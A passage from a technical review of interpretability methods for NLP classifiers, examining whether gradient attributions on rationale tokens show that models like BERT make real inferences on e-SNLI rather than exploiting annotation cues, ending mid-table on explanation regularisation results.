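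Guided backpropagation, a popular method that sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed both tests on image classifiers. It produced much the same pictures after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any model. The plain gradient passed because its scores changed substantially in both tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found, in its image experiments, that methods that don't modify backpropagation are sensitive to parameter randomisation.

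As the model's parameters were randomised, signed scores from gradient×input and integrated gradients soon lost all correlation with the original ones, but their absolute values still ranked the pixels similarly. This matters for the rationale share, which uses absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues say the similarity arises because the gradient is multiplied by the input, which does not change when the weights do. The same could happen with text. Suppose that randomisation turns the gradient's entries into independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The average size of gradient×input at token *i* is then about 0.8*σ*‖*e*ᵢ‖. A token whose embedding is twice as long gets twice the score on average, even though the network has learned nothing. If annotators happen to mark words with longer embeddings, the enrichment will be above 1 before training.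 The gradient norm avoids this direct effect because it does not multiply by the embedding.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that an attribution method can fail such a check even when it works properly. In an ordinary image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and both objects in an untrained one. With text, a random model and a trained one could likewise highlight the same words in a short sentence pair if annotators had marked nearly all the content words.

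Passing the test does not mean much either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost no similarity. They also found that randomising a single layer of an image network left many of its outputs close to the original ones. The network had skip connections, as BERT does, which carry information around a layer unchanged. When outputs change little, a faithful attribution should also change little, and the test would penalise it for that.

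A good attribution method must respond to what the model has learned, so if a method's scores don't change when the whole model changes, that is a reason to reject it. Scores that respond to training can still fall on the wrong tokens, so sensitivity alone is not enough to accept a method.

### Large gradients on irrelevant parts of the input

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) show this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the label. The classifiers reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

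Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which gradients also highlight places where the important feature appears in other examples. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradients highlighted the digit and little of the pattern.

They also prove that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Each input has *d* blocks. The signal is in one block from the first half, chosen at random, and every other block contains only weak noise. One classifier that separates the two labels by the widest possible margin has a loss gradient that is equally large at every block in the first half and zero at the rest. With ten blocks, the signal block gets a fifth of the attribution. Its base rate is 0.10, so the enrichment is 2. This enrichment looks like a clear but moderate preference for the signal block, even though no other block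 contains any information about the label.

This can happen because a gradient describes how the output would respond to a change in the input. Turning part of the square pattern into a digit would change the output, even if the pattern itself has no effect on it. In the soccer example, a classifier might have a large gradient at "soccer" because it has learned that a different sport often creates a contradiction, even though the contradiction here is between "five" and "ten" and has nothing to do with the sport.

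Leakage is not necessarily severe in text classifiers. When Bastings and colleagues inserted their artificial tokens at random positions, BERT's gradient norm still ranked those tokens at the top. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training largely removed the leakage in their image classifiers. This training teaches a model to withstand small worst-case changes to its input, but most fine-tuned text classifiers do not receive it.

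### An impossibility result for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients samples points all the way from a baseline to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this creates a problem of its own, although it might seem to make the method more reliable than a plain gradient. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient isn't complete.

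The theorem is about using a feature's score to infer how the output responds when that feature changes within some neighbourhood of its current value. It has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously across the neighbourhood and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline has values outside the neighbourhood.
- The model comes from a class of functions rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

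Suppose a researcher uses only the score to decide whether the output responds to the feature. Let *sensitivity* be the worst-case probability of detecting a response when there is one, and *specificity* the worst-case probability of reporting none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the score can guarantee anything better.

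In an invented example with one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model's output between 0 and 1 | Integrated gradients score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 2 | 0 |
| Stays at 2 throughout | 0 | 0 |

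The steadily rising model and the one that levels off have the same score, but only the steadily rising model's output changes when the input changes slightly. The model that levels off and the constant model behave identically near the input but have different scores.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so it doesn't establish how integrated gradients performs on models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. They checked whether the scores could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables but not on images.

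The result also applies only to small changes to the input. In the one-feature example, integrated gradients gives the exact effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a word matters. But with several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a word's score need not equal the effect of replacing that word.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. Scores for whole groups can avoid this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the change of interest, making it many times and recording what the model does.

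### Deleting tokens

Deletion tests apply this idea to text. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores that Carton and colleagues used for human rationales work for any set of tokens *R*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the original formulas from DeYoung and colleagues. If *p* is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input *x*, then

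comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(only *R*)

On these scales, the best evidence has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Carton and colleagues reversed the scale for sufficiency.) Suppose the soccer classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.67 for the full pair, 0.27 without "five" and "ten", and 0.61 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.06, so the two words score well on both measures.

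To test an attribution method, researchers compute the measures with *R* as the highest-scoring tokens and compare the results with those for the same number of random tokens. Input×gradient passed this test in Fayyaz and colleagues' masking experiments. To test whether the output depends on the human rationale, researchers let *R* be the marked words instead, which takes one extra run for each measure and no gradients. Researchers who already have human rationales can therefore test this dependence directly instead of inferring it from the rationale share.

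Zhou and colleagues object that deletion can miss features the model uses. This happened with the comment containing two personal attacks, either of which was enough for the label. Removing both together would show that the model uses them, but the researcher has to know which words to group.

A more general objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Removing the numbers from the soccer pair happens to leave two ordinary sentences, "Children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are children playing", whose correct label is entailment. But keeping only "five" and "ten" leaves an input that no annotator would have written. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the missing words or the strangeness of the input.

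Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that both gradients and word removal have a weakness. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a word. Removing words tests the right kind of change, but standard training does not prepare a model for missing words. They propose masking tokens at random during training, as they did for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They work for the company that developed the model and are making a case for it, but the remedy does not depend on the model's design, and earlier work applied it to fine-tuning. Masking changes how the classifier learns, so a deletion test on a classifier retrained this way does not necessarily describe the one already in use.

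### Retraining after deletion

Another way to make the altered inputs familiar is to train a new model on them. *ROAR* ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-scoring features from every training and test example, trains a new model of the same type, and measures how much accuracy falls. According to Shah and colleagues, several attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random scores in the original ROAR experiments on images.

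Shah and colleagues developed a variant called DiffROAR. They train one new model on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on equally many pixels with the smallest, then subtract the second accuracy from the first. A positive difference means the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful. For simple networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers but about the same as for random scores on pictures of clothing. For two larger networks, it was negative when the new models were trained on less than 40% of the pixels, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

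Retraining measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that relies only on feature *x*₁, in data where *x*₂ works equally well. If a researcher removes *x*₁ and retrains, the new model can switch to *x*₂ and reach the same accuracy. ROAR would then score a correct attribution to *x*₁ as wrong. This mistake is likely in natural language inference because its datasets contain many shortcuts. For example, a classifier may compare "five" with "ten", but a new one trained without numbers could get the same pairs right from words in the hypothesis that correlate with the label.

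The negative results from ROAR and DiffROAR are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't prove that gradients misidentify what a model uses. The two-block images are stronger evidence because Shah and colleagues could also use them to check the original classifiers, by blanking out the pattern.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

The tests can also give conflicting results. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients on the parameter randomisation test. It did substantially better than all three on a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured how the prediction changed.

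Shanklin and colleagues define this kind of conflict precisely. Two criteria are *rank-non-equivalent* if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations for which one criterion prefers the first explanation and the other prefers the second. They prove that this holds for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An invented example is the review "Superb cast, wonderful script, not a dull minute", which a classifier calls positive with a probability of 0.95. Each explanation consists of one word:

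| Explanation | Probability without the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different results here, and neither is a measurement error. "Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it alone is enough for a positive prediction. "Not" scores higher on comprehensiveness because without it the review reads as a complaint about a dull minute, while "wonderful" can make up for losing "superb".

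Even within one criterion, the ranking can reverse depending on how much the input changes. *Infidelity* uses an attribution to predict how much the output will fall after a given change to the input, and averages the squared error of that prediction. For the one-feature model whose output rises to 2 by the halfway point and then stays flat, the gradient at the input is 0 and integrated gradients gives 2. If the feature moves from 1 to 0.9, the output doesn't change, as the gradient predicts, while integrated gradients predicts a fall of 0.2. If the feature moves from 1 to 0, the output falls by 2, as integrated gradients predicts, while the gradient predicts no change.

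Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify their choice of criterion by what they want to learn from the explanation. Comprehensiveness is the more relevant of the two deletion measures for testing whether a classifier's output depends on the marked words, because it measures what happens without them. Sufficiency tests whether the classifier needs anything else.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They note that people can deliberately make attributions misleading while barely changing a model's predictions.

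### Testing the method before using it

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real classifier, developers train one that must use a known feature and check that their attribution method highlights it. For a study of the rationale share, the researcher would plant tokens in the same dataset and train the same type of model on it. The tokens should follow a two-token rule, since results on single-token tests poorly predict results on harder ones. For sentence pairs, one token could go in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. The researcher would then use the formula that works best on the planted tokens for the real rationales.

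The dry run also helps interpret the size of the share. If two planted tokens fully determine the label but receive only 40% of the attribution, a rationale share of 0.40 is not evidence that the classifier mostly uses other words. Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints would show whether the share rises as the classifier comes to depend on the planted tokens, because in the bird images it often did not.

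Planted tokens are easy to detect, however, because they have no other meaning and predict the label perfectly. The classifier that learns them is also not the one under study. Formulas that miss planted tokens can be ruled out, but the rest may still miss subtler evidence.

Agreement between methods helps only if the methods can fail independently. For BERT, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same scores, to two decimals, in all nine of Bastings and colleagues' tests. Both missed the single planted token in 71% of the short sentences, so a researcher who took their agreement as confirmation would have been wrong most of the time. A gradient norm and a deletion test are a better pair, because the norm measures sensitivity to small changes and the deletion test measures the effect of removing a token. If the gradient norm has passed a dry run and both methods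 single out the marked words, the researcher has good reason to say that this classifier's output depends on those words in this task. A different model or task needs its own dry run.

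## Can gradients fall on the right words without the right inference?

A classifier whose output depends on the marked words may still not combine them as the task requires. For example, it could give each word a fixed weight, add up the weights across both sentences, and output "contradiction" if the total exceeds 1.5.

In one example, the premise is "A man is sleeping", the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", and the marked words are "man" and "nobody". Before training, each of the seven words has a weight of 0.1. The gradient at a word is its weight, so the rationale share is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29, which equals the base rate. The weights total 0.7, too low for "contradiction". During training, the classifier sees many contradictions that contain "nobody", and that word's weight rises to 2.0. The total is now 2.6, the answer is correct, and the rationale share is 2.1 ÷ 2.6, or 0.81.

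These scores are perfectly faithful. Deleting "nobody" lowers the total by exactly 2.0 and changes the prediction. But the classifier never compares the sentences. If the premise is also "Nobody is sleeping", the correct label is entailment, yet the total rises to 4.4 and the classifier still predicts "contradiction".

Checking each word separately would raise suspicion here, because "nobody" gets 77% of the attribution and "man" only 4%. The check is worth doing but isn't conclusive. If training had also raised the weight of "man" to 2.0, the two words would score equally and their combined share would be 0.89, but the classifier would still only be adding word weights.

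### Addition and interaction

Let *a* and *b* represent two words, each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. One classifier outputs *a* + *b* and another outputs *a* × *b*, so only the second requires both words for a nonzero output.

| | *a* + *b* | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at *a*, both words present | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at *b*, both words present | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both words | 2 | 1 |
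| Output with either word alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |

The gradients are identical, so the gradient norm and gradient×input cannot distinguish the classifiers. Neither can deleting one word at a time, because the output falls by 1 in both cases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each word 1 for the sum and 0.5 for the product, but it also gives each word 0.5 for half the sum, (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2.

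*Second-order interaction scores* do separate them. The version based on deletion is

interaction = output with both − output with only *a* − output with only *b* + output with neither.

This is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product. The gradient version is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the gradient at one word changes as the other word changes. It is also 0 for the sum and 1 for the product.

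The deletion version takes four runs of the model for one marked pair. Scoring every pair takes many more runs. A thirteen-word text has 78 pairs and needs 92 runs, and a 400-token review has 79,800 pairs. Second derivatives take less computation, because one extra backward pass through the gradient calculation gives a token's interactions with all the others. But they can miss interactions in networks made of piecewise linear units, where they are zero almost everywhere.

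Interaction scores also depend on whether they are calculated from margins or probabilities. Suppose two words each add 2 to a margin that starts at 0. The margin has no interaction, but the probabilities with neither, one and both words are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which gives an interaction of −0.28. Researchers should therefore calculate interactions from margins. Even then, a non-zero score shows that the classifier combines two words, but not how. A classifier that had memorised the combination of "man" and "nobody" would have a high score and could still fail on "woman" and "nobody".

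### Cue words in inference datasets

A classifier close to one that only adds does well on real data from SNLI, the collection that e-SNLI annotates. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% of the labels right without the premise, using only fastText, a program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs.

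The cues come from how people wrote the sentences. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have used the same tricks. For false sentences, they used words like "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", which contradicts the many captions about dogs. For true sentences, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for possible ones they added a reason or purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence used "animals" and "outdoors".

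Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how much a single word reveals about the label:

*p*(label | word) = number of times the word occurs with that label ÷ number of times it occurs

In their count, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found similar figures in a larger sample of SNLI, where 93% of 592 occurrences of "Nobody" and 84% of 1,747 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. The hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" contains both words.

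To see whether stronger models also use such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and hard ones, which it had not. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on the easy pairs and 69–73% on the hard ones. They conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues. But fastText got every hard pair wrong by definition, so the models must have used something else to get most of them right, either the premise or subtler cues.

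The problem persists in newer work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's strongest features for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Datasets written by language models can be worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral almost the same instructions as the SNLI crowdworkers. BERT classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions.

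### Do annotators mark the cue words?

The additive classifier gets a high rationale share only if annotators mark the words it relies on. We can expect this in e-SNLI because a crowdworker who writes "Nobody is sleeping" to contradict a caption chooses "nobody" to create the contradiction, and another worker then highlights it for the same reason. The instructions also steer annotators away from words that both sentences share and towards the words the first worker added.

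Published examples fit this account. Camburu and colleagues illustrate entailment with a man who leans over a truck and is therefore touching it. "Touching" is on Poliak and colleagues' list of words that predict entailment, with a *p* of 0.83. In Fayyaz and colleagues' study, Llama-2 matches human rationales on "dog" with "cat" and "grazes" with "touching". Each pair includes a word that predicts the label, since "cat" predicts contradiction with a *p* of 0.84.

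Broader evidence is less direct. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), a large share of the words annotators highlighted in e-SNLI are verbs, nouns and adjectives. Many SNLI cues, such as "sleeping", "cat" and "tall", are too, but that doesn't show how often the highlighted words are cues. Researchers can measure this from public data by calculating what fraction of the highlighted hypothesis words have a *p* above, say, 0.8 for the pair's label.

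Attribution can fall on cue words. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) scored words in an SNLI model by leaving each one out, and reported that the scores correlated highly with the cues Gururangan and colleagues had identified. In two pairs that depended on the colour of a shirt, the word "wearing" scored high instead.

Annotators are not wrong to mark a word like "nobody", and a classifier is not wrong to depend on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a word:

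- Its *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label changes if another word that fits the context replaces it.
- Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for determining the label, so a good classifier should ignore it. Negation words are often necessary but rarely sufficient. In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Nobody can determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there, so even an ideal model must depend on it. A model errs when it treats "not" as enough by itself.

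Gradients and deletion both test whether a word is necessary by measuring how the output responds when that word changes. A sound classifier and the additive one should both respond strongly to "nobody". They differ in how the word's effect changes with the premise, which the rationale share does not measure.

### Experiments with shuffled words

Shuffling the words of a sentence keeps its cue words but destroys its grammar. If a classifier had to understand both sentences in a pair, shuffling should make its answers much less accurate.

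In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, rearranging each sentence so that no word kept its place. RoBERTa labelled at least one version correctly for 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, but a classifier that guessed at random would also almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. The more informative result is that when RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions. Random guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order would give 100%.

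Two experts in the task labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got 100%, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs it labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. They also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs, without changing its accuracy on ordinary ones. The model could therefore learn to detect shuffled text, although ordinary training had not encouraged this.

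In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in one sentence of each example across six binary classification tasks. They used only examples that their BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers had labelled correctly, balanced so that chance was 50%. After shuffling, accuracy was between 76% and 89% on five tasks but fell to 51% on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

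In the same experiment, Pham and colleagues tested attributions with LIME, which masks random sets of words and estimates how much each word contributes. After shuffling, the average size of the word scores fell by 0.036 on CoLA and by 0.019 on RTE, a small inference task, but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. A word's score can therefore stay nearly the same when the sentence around it becomes gibberish. However, the result comes from examples that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffles, which makes stable scores more likely. Gradients may also behave differently from LIME.

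A classifier that is insensitive to word order may still do more than add up evidence from individual words. The experiments shuffle words within each sentence, so a model can still find "five" in the premise and "ten" in the hypothesis and compare them. The results are better evidence that models could do without grammar than that they made no comparison.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated such tests on eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They did not fine-tune these models on the tasks. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives a change to the text:

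*R* = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) ÷ (accuracy before − chance)

With shuffled words, the four open-weight models kept 32–52% on MNLI but at most 27% on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to try to fool strong models. Sinha and colleagues' results for RoBERTa on MNLI convert to roughly 59% on this scale. The newer models seem somewhat more sensitive to word order, although the shuffling methods and the training differ.

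Part of what survives on MNLI comes from cues in the hypothesis. With shuffled words, the two OLMo 3 models lost 7 and 10 points less accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. The models might also have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs that no model could have seen. They had two other language models write hypotheses either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues. These are the ranges across the models they tested:

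| | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact text | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| *R* with nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| *R* with only nouns and verbs left | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Removing nouns leaves words like "not" in place, and all eight models handled the MNLI-style pairs better than the other style. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the negation words, and the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. The pattern is consistent, although most pairs had only one annotator and the two styles also differ in length.

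The first row of the table shows that all eight models did well on intact pairs without the usual cues, so they can probably make the inference when those cues are missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark can't be used to distinguish inference from reliance on cues if both score equally well on it. A rationale share on such a benchmark has the same limitation if annotators mark the cue words.

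### The reason that readers supply

People who see "man" and "nobody" highlighted will probably think that a sleeping man is somebody, so the hypothesis must be false. They supply that reasoning themselves, because the highlight shows only the two words and not how they are related.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain this mistake more generally by distinguishing the causal steps that led to a model's decision from the human-like intent that people read into those steps. An explanation can describe the steps accurately and still mislead people about the intent. For example, a reader might take a highlight to mean that the marked text supports the decision, is enough for the decision, or includes everything that mattered, but the highlight alone doesn't show which of these claims is true.

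Jacovi and Goldberg's main examples are models that first select some words and then classify the text from the selection alone. Such a model could encode its answer in the positions of the selected words, whatever the words mean. In one test on film reviews, a network given only these positions predicted the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. Gradient scores involve no such selection step, so this failure does not apply to them. But Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to heat-maps, which people can read as evidence for a decision or as a series of claims that one part of the input matters more than another. Neither reading implies that the model related two words to each other.

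Human highlights differ from gradient attributions because the annotator had a reason for them and, in e-SNLI, wrote it down. Camburu and colleagues checked that each explanation also used words outside the highlight, since a correct explanation must say how the key words are linked. They trained one network to predict labels and another to write explanations, both from the hypothesis alone. Cue words in the hypothesis were enough for the first network to label 66 of 100 test pairs correctly, but the second wrote only about 7 correct explanations.

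Jacovi and Goldberg advise against calling highlights "rationales" because the word suggests an intent that the model may not have. The risk of assuming such intent is greatest when a model's highlights match human ones, since readers can then easily attribute the humans' reasons to the model.

### When a high share tells more

All of this has less force if no marked word predicts the label by itself. Consider four pairs made from the same two sentences, with the totals from the additive classifier:

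| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Total | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is sleeping | Nobody is sleeping | Contradiction | 2.6 | Contradiction |
| Nobody is sleeping | A man is sleeping | Contradiction | 2.6 | Contradiction |
| Nobody is sleeping | Nobody is sleeping | Entailment | 4.4 | Contradiction |
| A man is sleeping | A man is sleeping | Entailment | 0.8 | Not contradiction |

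If a dataset contains equal numbers of these four pairs, "nobody" in the hypothesis appears with each label half the time, and so does "man". The additive classifier still gets three of the four right, but no choice of weights gets all four. Taken together, the two contradictions contain the same words as the two entailments, so their scores add up to the same sum (here 5.2). The contradictions therefore can't both score above the threshold while the entailments both score below it.

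Accuracy well over 75% on such pairs shows that a classifier combines words across the sentences. If its rationale share is also high, the marked words are probably the ones it combines. The same share on SNLI would show much less.

To check whether a dataset meets the condition, researchers can start by calculating *p*(label | word) for the marked words. If the values stay close to each label's overall frequency, no single marked word predicts the label well. This check can miss cues that aren't individual words. Poliak and colleagues found few words that strongly predicted a label in FN+, a dataset made by replacing words with paraphrases, yet a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. It seems to have relied on whether the hypothesis was grammatical, since 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared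 with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

The next step is to check that the full model is much more accurate than classifiers that cannot make the inference, such as the hypothesis-only and additive ones. Such a gap is achievable, since the hypothesis-only model in Poliak and colleagues' tests did no better than the majority label on four of ten datasets. A strong classifier is best for this comparison, because fastText finds fewer of the cues in SNLI than BERT does.

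*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored an F1 of 21–29% from the hypotheses alone, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that always gives the same answer would have an average F1 of about 17% on three equally common labels, so the low scores may partly result from favoring one answer. A model also can't have learned the cues in the dataset's hypotheses unless it trained on them.

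Researchers should also run the classifier they are studying without the premise, because it may have learned the answer in pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, but the language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages.

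Some cues span both sentences, and a hypothesis-only test can't detect them. A classifier could label all four pairs in the table correctly by answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences contain the same words, without knowing what "nobody" means. HANS, a test set for this shortcut, contains pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. Joshi and colleagues report that BERT recognised only 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, and RoBERTa-large 56.2%. Attribution helps little here because a method that worked perfectly would highlight every token, as *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) points out.

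Word overlap is also easy to miss when removing cues from a dataset. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) searched for cues in a dataset whose creators had edited it to remove them, and found only a weak overlap cue. Researchers can give the additive classifier the amount of overlap as an extra input and see whether its accuracy rises. This works only for cues they have thought of, so the more direct check is to edit a marked word so that the correct label changes, and see whether the prediction changes with it.

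## Does training a model to focus on rationale tokens improve its reasoning?

A classifier's rationale share and its accuracy can rise together during training without either causing the other, so researchers can learn more by raising the share themselves. *Explanation regularisation* does this by adding a training penalty that pushes attributions or attention towards rationale tokens. Researchers can then test whether the classifier does better where shortcuts fail, as might be expected if focusing on those tokens went with making the intended inference.

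### How the penalty works

Training minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* · *L*(penalty)

The task loss is the usual loss for predicting labels. The penalty grows as the model's scores differ more from the human annotations, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a version for gradients in which people mark the input features that should not matter. Let *A*ᵢ be 1 for those features and 0 for the rest. The penalty for one example is

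*L*(penalty) = Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)²

where *x*ᵢ is feature *i* and *p*ₖ is the probability of label *k*. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features instead of enlarging them at relevant ones. A confident classifier can properly have small gradients even at relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Summing over all the labels keeps the penalty active when the classifier is confident. With two labels, the derivative inside the brackets is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the margin. When the probability *p* is 0.99, this derivative is 98% of the size of the margin gradient, while the gradient of the ordinary loss is only 1% of it.

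Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on these test images. When they penalised gradients at the squares, accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

Another experiment used tiny coloured images in two classes that either of two rules could separate. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. With a penalty on gradients at the corners, the network learned the rule about the top pixels instead. The penalty discouraged use of the corners but contained no information about the top pixels, so the network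 learned that rule from the labels.

For text, researchers usually start from rationales, which mark the tokens that matter. A gradient version of the penalty rescales gradient×input scores to between 0 and 1 and measures their distance from the human labels, which are 1 for marked tokens and 0 for all others. This takes extra computation because updating the parameters requires differentiating the gradients.

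An attention version is cheaper. It typically uses the attention weights from BERT's special classification token to every token in the last layer. One simple penalty, called attention mass, adds up the attention on unmarked tokens and divides it by the number of tokens *n*:

*L*(penalty) = (1 − attention share) ÷ *n*

If "five" and "ten" receive 40% of the attention in the thirteen-word example, the penalty is 0.60 ÷ 13, or 0.046. Training with this penalty directly optimises the rationale share as measured by attention.

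Both versions treat every unmarked word as irrelevant. The grey squares were irrelevant, but annotators of film reviews leave much valid evidence unmarked, and the penalty discourages the model from using that evidence.

### Early gains

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained BigBird, a transformer, on either film-review snippets from SST or e-SNLI. They tested it on other datasets for the same task: product, restaurant and long film reviews for sentiment, and MNLI for inference. The table shows accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 (the average of the per-label F1 scores) for inference. An *order* penalty only requires marked tokens to score higher than unmarked ones.

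| Penalty | SST | Other reviews (average of three datasets) | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.9 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient×input, absolute error | 94.1 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient×input, order | 94.4 | 87.3 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, squared error | 94.7 | 94.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 |

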